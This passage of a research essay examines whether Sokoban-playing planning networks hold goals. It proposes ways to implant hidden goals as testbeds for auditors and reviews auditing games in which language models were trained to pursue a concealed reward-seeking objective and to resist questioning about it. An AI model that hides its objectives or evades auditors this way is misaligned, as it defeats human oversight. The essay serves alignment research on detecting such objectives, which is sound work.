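so with two boxes and 20 steps to go, the return is 10 points. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the value head itself probably counts active squares in the path channels. Such a count describes the plan that the network currently holds. It doesn't explain why the network holds that plan and not another.

The failure to find a value for each plan is only weak evidence that there is none. The probe was trained to predict one number for the whole position, so it was never trained to give different values to two routes on the same board. A better test would use levels with one good route and one bad one, and train a probe to tell them apart using activations from before the network settles on either.

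### The channels that mark targets

Boxes seem to go to targets mostly because of the network's fixed weights, rather than because of an activation that could take another value. The encoder's filters start the routes. Eight channels mainly mark targets and so look like a representation of the agent's goal, but they are known only to help stop routes at targets.

A mark on a target also only records where something is, and an agent that had learned to keep boxes away from targets would need the same marks. A record of which target the agent means to fill next would be closer to an intention. The 2024 study trained a probe for this, but editing the activations with it rarely changed the agent's action as intended. Either the network doesn't store its next target as a separate fact, or it stores it in a form that the probe didn't detect.

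### The strength of a planned route

In the most ambitious proposal, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels resemble a Q function, which gives the return an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given position and acts well afterwards. On a box's square, the "box down" activation would be the value of pushing the box down and the "box right" activation the value of pushing it right. The winner-takes-all mechanism would then select the higher value.

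There is something to this. A Q function passes value back from each position to the one before it:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next position, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The extension kernels similarly carry positive activations back from targets and negative activations back from walls.

However, the path activations differ numerically from true Q values. Suppose the last push of a level earns 1 point for the box and 10 for finishing, minus 0.1 for the step, so its Q value is 10.9. With a discount factor of 0.97, the push before it is worth −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.9, or about 10.47, and the one before that about 10.06. Every extra step lowers the value at the start of the route, so an agent that compared true Q values would choose the shorter of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the path activations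 don't seem to include the discount or the step penalty.

Routes also grow forwards from boxes, which is another difficulty for the "value" interpretation. These segments are active before they reach any target, so their strength can't yet reflect expected reward. The same paper also describes a path channel as representing the propensity to move in a given direction. That description fits the evidence at least as well as "value" does and assumes less.

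### Making the network choose the longer route

If the network ignores length when comparing routes, it should be possible to make it choose the longer of two. Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on a level where a box can reach a target by a 13-square route on the left or a 7-square route on the right. Normally the network would complete the short route first and suppress the other. To prevent this, they wrote both routes into its initial hidden state, each with two squares missing, and let it continue from there.

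Both routes reached the target, but the long one arrived with stronger activation. The researchers attribute this to the kernels that extend a route in a straight line. The winner-takes-all mechanism then erased the short route, leaving the network with the 13-square one. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short route instead.

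The training reward is clearly higher for the short route. If this is the only box, and counting only the pushes, the short route is worth about 8.5 points at the start and the long one about 6.5. A planner that compared returns would have chosen the short route both times, because the penalty for pushing the box along a route is the same however much of that route is already in the hidden state.

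Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network favours a valid plan that is close to completion over a short one. It usually ends up with short routes anyway, because the kernels can extend a route by only a few squares per tick, so short routes are completed sooner. On this account, the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the computation, and no number in the network represents a penalty for each step.

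This is a clever experiment, but it covers only one level and two starting states. In the first test, both routes had equally far to go, so activation strength decided the outcome, not a head start. In the second, the route that was ahead was also the shorter one. Neither test put the longer route ahead by a square. A test that did would also need mirrored copies of the level, because the trained weights favour some directions over others. In the main network, for example, "box down" reinforces itself more than "box right" does, which can break a tie.

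The paper's claim that the path channels do not capture plan length at all is also too strong. On large boards, activations fade as a route grows, so a long route will often have somewhat weaker activations than a short one. Writing both routes in by hand may have removed that difference.

The step penalty does affect the agent's behaviour in other ways. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of the agent for 800 million steps with an extra action, standing still. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the version. The agents stood still more often when the penalty for it was lower, but the total number of steps they spent pacing or standing still stayed roughly constant. Training had adapted their behaviour to the penalty, but each new penalty required a newly trained network.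 If an agent represented the step penalty as a quantity and used it in planning, researchers might be able to change its behaviour by editing that quantity.

The kernels thus contain at least three preferences that help select a plan, favoring routes that connect early, straight lines over turns, and some directions over others. Only the first resembles anything in the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this departure from the training reward benign, which is fair for ordinary levels, where the short route nearly always connects first. It is still a small example of the problem that worried Hubinger and colleagues, in which two criteria agree throughout training but differ when someone arranges an unusual situation.

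### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

FAR.AI's answer to this question has changed more than once. In its July 2024 announcement, Taufeeque and colleagues already called the network a mesa-optimizer and wrote that they had replicated the one Guez and colleagues found. They also wrote that finding where networks evaluate plans is crucial to solving inner alignment. The paper behind the announcement was more cautious. The agent's plan changed over time, but the researchers had not found two plans represented at once or any comparison of plans' values. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search.

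At about the same time, Bush and colleagues saw similar revisions in their own agent and thought these suggested a search that evaluates plans. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of both groups' papers. In the later *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

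New evidence accounts for part of this change. The analysis of the weights removed one of the two reasons for the earlier doubt by showing two complete routes for one box active at the same time, and a mechanism that removes one of them. The other reason was removed by reinterpretation. Nobody found a separate value for each plan, but Taufeeque and colleagues now treat the plan's own activation as its value. They are a little more cautious in their conference slides, where they call it "sort of a value function".

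Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer's search to be internal. The Sokoban agent meets this condition because routes form and compete in its hidden state while the board stays the same.

The space of options that the network searches is harder to describe. The network clearly has several options at once for the route of a single box, but the evidence that it does for complete solutions is much weaker. Bush and colleagues saw the arrows direct a box first to one target and then to another, but nobody has shown the network holding two different orders of pushes and choosing between them. The agent that keeps swapping two boxes on the same target doesn't seem to compare whole solutions, at least on that level.

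An optimizer must also pick options that score high on its objective. This test is circular if a route's score is just the strength of its activation, because the network then picks the highest-scoring route by definition. An ordinary image classifier also outputs the label with the strongest activation, and it isn't an optimizer. The test is meaningful only if activation strength tracks something that makes one route better than another. It partly does, since routes that run into walls lose strength. But the shorter route didn't get the stronger activation when length was the main difference, and tiny changes to an obstacle sometimes make the network settle on a worse plan.

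The hardest requirement to meet is that the network represent its objective explicitly. A sceptic can describe everything known about the network without mentioning a goal. Filters start routes at boxes and targets, kernels lengthen them, walls erase them, and the strongest route survives. These fixed local rules together get boxes onto targets. On this view, "put the boxes on the targets" is our summary of what the rules achieve, just as "keep the water in" is our summary of what a bottle cap does.

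Unlike a bottle cap, the network computes something and tries another route when one is blocked, so the comparison is too harsh. Being fixed doesn't count against the network either. A* with its goal test written into the code is still an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms in general as optimizers. The sceptic can fairly point out that nobody has settled whether the goal test and the search are separate in the network, as they are in A*, or whether the goal exists only in the rules that find routes.

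On present evidence, the network searches for box routes and selects them by a simple criterion, a legal connection between a box and a target that forms early and strongly. It therefore does more than react to the current board, but it seems to fall well short of what most readers would take "agentic mesa-optimizer" to mean. The label may matter less than the dispute implies, because a network with the wrong destination built into its filters would take boxes to the wrong place just as reliably whatever we called it. Hubinger and colleagues also concede in a footnote that they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

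### Two networks that solve mazes

FAR.AI's earlier maze network, which fills dead ends, shows how little a network can do and still satisfy the definition. It learned from pictures of solved mazes, not from reward, and because its mazes had no loops, it never had to compare paths. Its author still counted it as a learned optimizer, but thought its range of goals was too narrow for studying more capable optimizers. The same objection applies somewhat less strongly to the Sokoban agent, because that agent does choose between alternatives, but all its known plans have the form "take this box to that target".

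*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks for goals more directly. It studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that was trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

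In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

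"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" identifies 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network that mark where the cheese is. Replacing their activations with ones from a different maze changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a high value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze.

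The control was only partial. Mini and colleagues measured it by taking the direct path to each square and calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the moves along it. On 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step figures, so they correspond to chances of about 1.3% and 2.6% of following a ten-step path without a wrong turn. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

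These channels may also represent only where the cheese is, not a goal. An agent with a false belief about the cheese's location would walk to the wrong place even if its goal were unchanged. Another of the paper's experiments is some evidence for this. The researchers took the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. When they subtracted this difference, the network often behaved as if it could no longer detect the cheese. When they added it, the network was no more likely to go to the cheese than before. If the difference had measured how strongly cheese attracts the network, adding it should probably have had some effect.

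*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many channels in that layer indicate which way to go, but when the cheese is outside the training region, they often indicate the way to the top right instead of the way to the cheese. The cheese's location can be marked correctly in one part of the network even when the network goes somewhere else, so an auditor who found only the cheese channels might well conclude that the network's goal was to reach the cheese.

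A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, trained a smaller network on a maze game with a gem and up to three keys that the agent has to collect in a fixed order. The researchers then put the network in a maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of these objects. It went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and it could still navigate the maze.

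According to the study, adding a constant probably makes the network behave as if it had reached a later stage of the game, rather than directly switching its goal, because activations in that layer rise as the agent collects keys. The study also notes that even a reliable intervention may not use the mechanism by which the network normally chooses its target.

### What redirecting a planner would have to show

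Most successful interventions on the Sokoban agents changed their plans, but the agents still took boxes to targets. FAR.AI's agent usually found a better route once the researchers stopped interfering. This persistence is some of the best evidence that the agent's planning has a fixed goal. It doesn't show where in the network that goal is, or whether anyone could change it.

An edit that changed the destination would be more informative, provided that the agent planned the rest itself. It should find its own route to the new destination, walk round to the correct side of the box and, if a wall appears in the way, find another route to the same place. Forcing its next move or drawing a whole new route into the path channels wouldn't count, because the edit would then be doing the agent's planning.

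The edit would also have to change the agent's goal, not just the network's information about the board. If researchers made the network mark an empty square as a target and the agent then pushed a box there, that would confirm that the agent uses those marks, but painting a target on the input image would have the same effect. To change the goal, a single edit would have to make the agent push boxes to a different kind of square on every level while the network still marked the real targets correctly.

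The encoder filters that start routes at targets would be a natural place to try this. Researchers could change them so that routes start at squares of a new colour, and leave the filters that feed the target-marking channels unchanged. Swapping the two colours throughout the encoder would be no better than swapping them in the input image. Researchers would probably also need to adjust the stop signals, since a route has to end at its new destination. The changed activations should stay within their normal range, and the agent should no longer be drawn to the old targets when both kinds of square are on the board.

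The interventions that Taufeeque and colleagues report change routes, moves or the distance over which a plan can grow, but none gives the agent a new kind of destination. If an edit did that and worked on new levels without retraining, it would be reasonable to say that the network has a goal separate from its way of finding routes. The sceptic's description of a fixed routine would look more accurate if every attempt to change the destination also damaged the route-finding.

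## Training a planner to pursue an unintended goal

To check whether a method finds a planner's goal, researchers need a planner whose makers chose its goal in advance. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to give such a goal to a DRC or any similar network that learned to plan in a puzzle game. Existing work consists of a handful of proposals from 2019, a series of experiments in which simpler agents learned unintended goals, and a few attempts to change an agent's goal by further training or by copying weights.

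Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposed several experiments. One was to train an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives call for different behaviour. Another was to let an agent observe its own reward, then later show it a false reward to find out whether it had absorbed a goal or was following the signal. Hubinger thought the first experiment might need an optimization procedure built into the network, but later agents learned unintended goals without one. Also in 2019, Matthew Barnett suggested a maze with keys and chests as an environment, which Langosco and colleagues later built.

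Researchers can give a Sokoban planner an unintended goal by training it on levels where two goals coincide, rewarding it for a second goal, or editing a network that already plans.

### Levels on which two goals coincide

If the reward is correct and the agent still learns a different goal, that is an inner alignment failure in the strict sense. Langosco and colleagues produced several such failures. In one, an agent playing the game CoinRun ran to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin.

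They then made the wall at the end permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although the critic's value estimate was highest just in front of it. Apparently, the policy had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's value estimate would have misidentified it.

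In the maze with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. This suggests that it pursued things that look like keys, a cruder goal than owning keys.

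It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour over shape, but found that changing only the random seed could reverse it. The study traced the behaviour to the colour channel (red, green or blue) that the agent arbitrarily learns to use for detecting its goal.

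A Sokoban version could use colour alone, since FAR.AI's agent receives one coloured pixel per square. Every target in training could be purple, a mixture of red and blue, while the test levels would contain some squares that are only red and others that are only blue. The network's encoder adds up the colours' contributions before the network starts planning a route, so researchers could try to predict from the weights which squares would attract boxes. Some agents would probably respond weakly to both colours, leaving no clear goal to find.

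The two goals need not coincide perfectly during training. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. They had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so their training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

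Shah and colleagues also tested an agent that could observe its past rewards, much as Hubinger had suggested. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and did far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included the falling reward.

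Even perfect feedback may not remove this kind of ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, and proves that no feedback based only on behaviour can guarantee success.

### How rare the revealing levels must be

Anyone using this method needs to know how many training levels can distinguish the two goals before the agent learns the intended one. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied the question more systematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

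In their theoretical argument, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels that separate the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, training may end with that agent, though the argument does not show that this is likely.

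In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a simulated mouse moved through small grid mazes. In one environment, cheese usually lay in the top left corner. In another, it usually lay on a dish. A third had 3 keys and 10 chests on ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests on levels that separated the intended goal from the unintended one. The researchers varied α, the share of training levels that separated the goals, from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key environments until α reached about 10%. In the dish environment, 1% was enough to prevent this.

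The threshold differed by a factor of ten between small mazes that look much alike, and nobody has measured it for Sokoban. Leaving out all levels that separate the two goals is therefore the safest way to preserve the unintended one.

The choice of training levels also affects which goal the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that train more often on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. These tend to be levels where pursuing the wrong goal earns a low return. In the corner environment, all of these methods produced the intended goal at a share of 1%. The strongest method, which also made random changes to levels and calculated regret from the exact best return, was robust at every share above zero. With a rougher estimate of the best return, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the key environment.

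Sokoban researchers could cause a similar effect by accident. Guez and colleagues made their medium and hard sets by keeping levels that a trained agent failed to solve. Filtering levels this way with an agent that had the wrong goal would favour the levels that expose that goal.

### Paying for a second goal

Adding a secret bonus to the reward, perhaps one that applies only when a cue appears on the board, makes the result easier to control. The agent's goal then conflicts with the announced reward but matches the actual one, so this is not strictly an inner alignment failure. The difference hardly matters for testing an auditor, because the auditor still has to find an undisclosed goal.

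The makers could also give the bonus early in training and finish with the ordinary reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence that a goal learned early can survive later training on a different one. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to walk to an object of a given colour and shape in an eight-by-eight maze. Some agents had one training stage of 3 million steps, and others had a second stage of the same length with another object. Brown and Young then had each agent choose between two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

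The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's choices to fit a score for each object. On the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time. Features of the first goal remained somewhat attractive after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't share them. A feature that appeared in both goals became more attractive, and it also kept the agent from learning much about the second goal's other feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen with their yellow line.

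Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object changes those values until the object is worth a fixed amount k. If all features are equally easy to learn, the update is approximately

w′ = w + φ · (k − w·φ) / |φ|²

where w is the list of values and φ lists the object's features. Take two features, "target" and "mark", and let k = 1. A plain target is then (1, 0) and a marked target (1, 1).

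If an agent trains on plain targets first, its values for the target and the mark become (1, 0). A marked target is then already worth 1, so later training on marked targets changes nothing. If the agent trains on marked targets first, its values become (0.5, 0.5), and later training on plain targets raises them to (1, 0.5). A marked target is now worth 1.5 and a plain one 1, so the agent still prefers marked targets, although its last training stage didn't reward the mark.

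If Sokoban agents learn in a similar way, training FAR.AI's released agent further on levels where every target has a mark would be useless. The levels would need plain and marked targets side by side, with a bonus that depends on which one the agent fills. This is only a rough guide, because a version of the model that ignored the order of training fitted the data almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the agents' preferences. Brown and Young also used one seed per agent and a single type of network, and they didn't examine whether the networks plan.

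Training a planner to switch between two goals on a cue also seems feasible. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a small agent trained by rapidly alternating between two very similar objectives. The agent earned high average returns on both, across different random seeds. The author took this to suggest that it had modular representations that can support either objective. But an agent with a separate set of habits for each objective could earn the same scores, so anyone using a cue in Sokoban would have to rule that out.

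### Editing a trained planner

The third method is to change some of the weights of an agent that already plans, such as those in the encoder filters that start routes at targets. This would leave most of the network unchanged, and the people who made the change would know exactly where in the network the new goal is.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* provides the closest evidence that this could work. The study fine-tuned copies of an agent on other objectives, then copied some of the changed weights back into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to perform as well on a new objective as the fine-tuned copy. The same share of FAR.AI's DRC(3,3), 0.01% to 1%, would be roughly 130 to 13,000 weights. But linear probes found no more information about the agent's goal in its activations than a baseline did.

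Copying weights still requires training an agent on the new objective first. It could narrow down where the new goal is, which would give researchers something to compare an auditor's answer with. Editing by hand would be more informative, because success would show that researchers understand how the network chooses destinations.

Some edits would change behaviour without giving the agent a goal. For example, strengthening the network's existing bias towards "box down" routes would send more boxes downwards first, but the agent wouldn't seek any particular result. A practical weakness of edited networks is that an auditor could immediately find every change by subtracting FAR.AI's original weights, which are public, from the edited ones.

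### A worked design for Sokoban

The design below is an untested illustration. It uses a secret bonus because the designers can separately adjust the size of the bonus and how often a cue appears.

Under FAR.AI's rewards, a 30-step solution is worth 11 points. On some levels, one of the four targets has a slightly different colour. If the agent fills this target first, it receives a 2-point bonus, once per level. The other rules stay the same.

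A solution that earns the bonus in 30 steps is worth 13 points. Each extra step costs 0.1, so the bonus pays for up to 20 extra steps, at which point the total is back to 11. But training maximizes the discounted return, and with γ = 0.97 a detour also delays every later reward. Suppose the ordinary solution places its boxes on steps 8, 15, 22 and 30, and the detour comes before the first box. The ordinary solution then has a discounted return V of about 4.54, and the bonus is worth b = 2 × 0.97⁷, or about 1.62. A detour of d steps pays if

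0.97ᵈ · (V + b) − 0.1 · (1 − 0.97ᵈ) / 0.03 > V

With d = 6 the left-hand side is about 4.57, and with d = 7 it is about 4.33. The bonus therefore pays for six extra steps, not 20. The same calculation gives these limits for other bonuses:

| Bonus | Extra steps it pays for, without discounting | Extra steps it pays for, with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 |
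| 5 | 50 | 13 |

A small bonus is hard to notice because the agent should pursue the marked target only when doing so sacrifices almost no other reward. A larger bonus leads to long detours that an observer would find odd. Above about 7 points, the agent could even get more reward by making a level unsolvable in order to fill the marked target first, and the drop in solve rate would reveal this behavior.

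The frequency of the cue has a separate effect. Suppose the mark falls on a random target, so that an ordinary agent fills the marked one first a quarter of the time. Suppose also that changing the order takes four extra steps on the other levels. With a bonus of 2, an agent that always pursues the mark differs from an ordinary one as follows:

| Share of levels with a mark | Levels per 1,000 on which play differs | Average extra steps per level | Average extra reward per level |
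|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 75 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 375 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 750 | 3 | 1.2 |

At 10%, the goal would barely show in overall statistics. If solution length varies by about ten steps from level to level, someone comparing two agents on different random levels would need around 9,000 levels per agent to detect an average difference of 0.3 steps. They would need far fewer if they ran both agents on the same levels.

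A rare cue also provides a weaker training signal for the goal. At 1%, the bonus adds about a thousandth to the average return, and the agent might never learn to pursue it. But two billion steps contain more than 60 million 30-step episodes, so even 1% would provide over 600,000 marked levels, though only a trial could show whether that is enough.

Researchers can avoid this trade-off by making the cue frequent in training but rare in the levels the auditor receives. An agent trained with marks on half its levels could learn the goal thoroughly and still appear normal on standard Boxoban levels, which have no marks.

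A drawback of this design is that the hidden goal concerns which target the agent fills first, and nobody has worked out how FAR.AI's network decides the order of its boxes. A bonus for pushing any box across a marked floor square would depend instead on routes, which researchers understand much better. Rewarding order would give auditors a harder test but would also make it harder for the planner's makers to confirm that the planner had adopted the goal.

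### Checking the agent before an audit

The makers have to establish whether the planner has a hidden goal before they hand it to an auditor. Otherwise, if the auditor finds none, they can't tell whether the auditor failed or there was no goal to find. Shah and colleagues required three things of their own examples: the agent behaves badly in the new setting, it visibly keeps its abilities, and it does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task that can count as its goal. These conditions concern only behaviour, so a planner needs stricter checks.

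**Normal play.** The agent should solve about as many levels as one trained without the bonus. The makers should test this on medium levels, measuring marked and unmarked ones separately. A lower solve rate on both suggests the extra training has damaged the agent. If the rate falls only on marked levels, the agent probably goes for the marked target without checking how this affects the rest of the level. A 2-point bonus never makes this worthwhile, so the agent has more likely learned a reflex than a new objective.

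The most direct test uses four copies of each new level that differ only in which target is marked. An ordinary agent should usually fill the same target first in all four, while an agent with the implanted goal should fill the marked target first whenever that takes few extra moves. If the agent fills the marked target first in only about 25% of the copies, that would mean it hasn't learned the goal. If it does so reliably on training levels but not on new ones, it has memorized something about the training levels. If it does so only when the marked target is close, it may be pushing the nearest box towards the nearest bright colour.

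The agent might not stop pursuing the mark at exactly six extra steps. FAR.AI's network doesn't seem to represent the step penalty as a quantity, so an agent trained the same way might accept some longer detours and refuse some shorter ones.

Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal way to separate goals from memorized routes. They calculate how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some reward, and how probable it is if the agent is a "device" that follows a fixed rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when they moved its starting point. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in Sokoban it would probably work only on very small boards, but moving the starting point works in any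 environment.

An agent that passes these tests may still not use its planner to pursue the new goal. Probes like those of Bush and colleagues can show whether it does. If the agent does plan for this goal, a route from a box to the marked target should appear early and influence the order of the moves. If researchers then block this route with a wall, the network should find another route to the same target.

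There are two main ways to fail this check. In a reflex, the mark affects the next move directly, and the planned routes show something else until the agent acts. A second policy is harder to detect. The network might have one set of routines for ordinary levels and another for marked ones, each with its own way of choosing moves. These are the results to expect from four tests:

| Test | Changed objective | Reflex | Second policy |
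|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the marked target first would lose the level | Fills another target first | Fills the marked target anyway | Depends on the marked levels in training |
| The mark moves to another target before the first push | Plans a new route | Turns towards the mark, even if this traps a box | May plan again or become confused |
| The level has more boxes than in training | Marked and ordinary levels suffer about equally | Still goes for the mark but solves fewer levels | Marked levels suffer more |
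| Researchers erase what the ordinary path channels carry over | Both kinds of level suffer | The pull towards the mark survives | Marked levels suffer less |

The last test adapts the erasure experiment of Taufeeque and colleagues. The makers would first have to identify the path channels in the new network using only unmarked levels. None of the four tests is decisive, because a second policy could share many channels with the first. A network might also combine all three mechanisms, since a reflex that starts the right route would make planning easier.

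An agent with a second policy may still be useful for an audit, since it can pursue the marked target competently and Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how it must do so. But it would be a poor test of a method meant to find the objective a planner uses, because an auditor could correctly report that the ordinary planner simply puts boxes on targets and still be wrong about the agent as a whole.

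The makers also need clean control agents, which have the same training without the hidden goal. These should start from the same weights, see the same marked levels and train for the same number of steps. Giving them the bonus at random would be better than giving them none, because their rewards would then have similar statistics without favouring the marked target. If the controls also fill marked targets first, the preference comes from the new colour rather than the bonus.

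Researchers need to train several agents of each kind, because the random seed can affect which goal an agent learns. They should report each agent's result separately. If half of the agents always followed the mark and the other half ignored it, averaging the results would make it look as if every agent had a weak preference for the mark.

Controls also prevent an auditor from succeeding for the wrong reason. An auditor who compared a fine-tuned agent with FAR.AI's released weights would find differences whether or not the agent had a hidden goal, and only a control with similar differences would show that they are not enough to identify a hidden goal. A related problem affects language models trained to hide an objective. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning can vary significantly with the training method, and that it is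 unclear whether they apply to behaviours that arise naturally. The makers of a Sokoban test could partly address this by fine-tuning some agents from the released checkpoint, training others from scratch with the bonus, and training a third group on ambiguous levels without the bonus.

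## Auditing a planner for a hidden goal

Researchers could test an auditor on a planner whose makers know its hidden goal, with agents that have no hidden goal for comparison. Nobody appears to have done this with a Sokoban agent. The closest precedent is an exercise in which the people who trained a language model kept its goal secret from the people who investigated it.

### An auditing game with a language model

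For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings to score a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained Claude on fake articles and papers that described these errors, and rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

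The model also began to exploit the other five errors, and new ones described in a news article in its prompt. This is good evidence for a single objective, because nothing connects chocolate in recipes with the other habits except the claim that reward models rate them highly. At first the model sometimes gave this explanation when asked, so the researchers also trained it not to reveal it.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's behaviour to reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them:

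| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it, for example a private note about what it should not mention. All three successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the fake documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining text the teams had received. Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only talked to the model, so its access to the training data is the most likely reason it succeeded and Team 4 did not.

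Team 1's quick success is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appeared. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until one led to text about reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence, done without using the model, ranked a fake document 20th.

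The features did have an advantage when the auditor started from odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives the example of an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the training data for similar text only finds more recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model errors. Turning those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. The game had only four teams, of different sizes, so its results don't establish which methods are best.

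### A copy that was harder to question

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and released the result. They replaced reinforcement learning with training on pairs of better and worse answers. They also built an automated questioner to draw out the model's objective, then trained the model to resist revealing it.

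The questioner often succeeded before this last stage but almost never afterwards, even when it knew the secret or could prefill answers. Two other black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, had worked on the original model but did not work on the replica. When Marks and colleagues let the original model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model errors. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% did.

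The replica still recommended films for no reason and wrote whole numbers with decimal places, so anyone who chatted with it could have noticed that something was wrong. The black-box methods did not reveal why. One autoencoder feature was active both when the model exploited an error and when it read the fake documents. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, so an auditor might well have passed over it. There was no blind game this time to test whether an auditor would have.

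### What has no counterpart in Sokoban

A Sokoban agent can't communicate in language, so an auditor can't ask about its goal, prefill its answers, or have it play another character. For the same reason, its makers don't need to train it not to disclose its goal when questioned.

Searching for suspicious text wouldn't help either, because Sokoban levels contain no words. In the language-model game, the training data described the objective in words, and Marks and colleagues list this among the game's main limitations. A planner is a more realistic test in that respect.

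A newer method also depends on language. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims about what its grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whether the researchers had trained a model to please its user, its grader or the company's leadership. A Sokoban agent has no beliefs about a grader that a document could change, but the same kind of comparison, between two cases that differ in only one respect, works very well on a board.

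### Playing levels

In one untested design, one target on some levels has a slightly different colour, and the agent earns a 2-point bonus for filling that target first. The auditor would receive several agents, only some of which have this goal.

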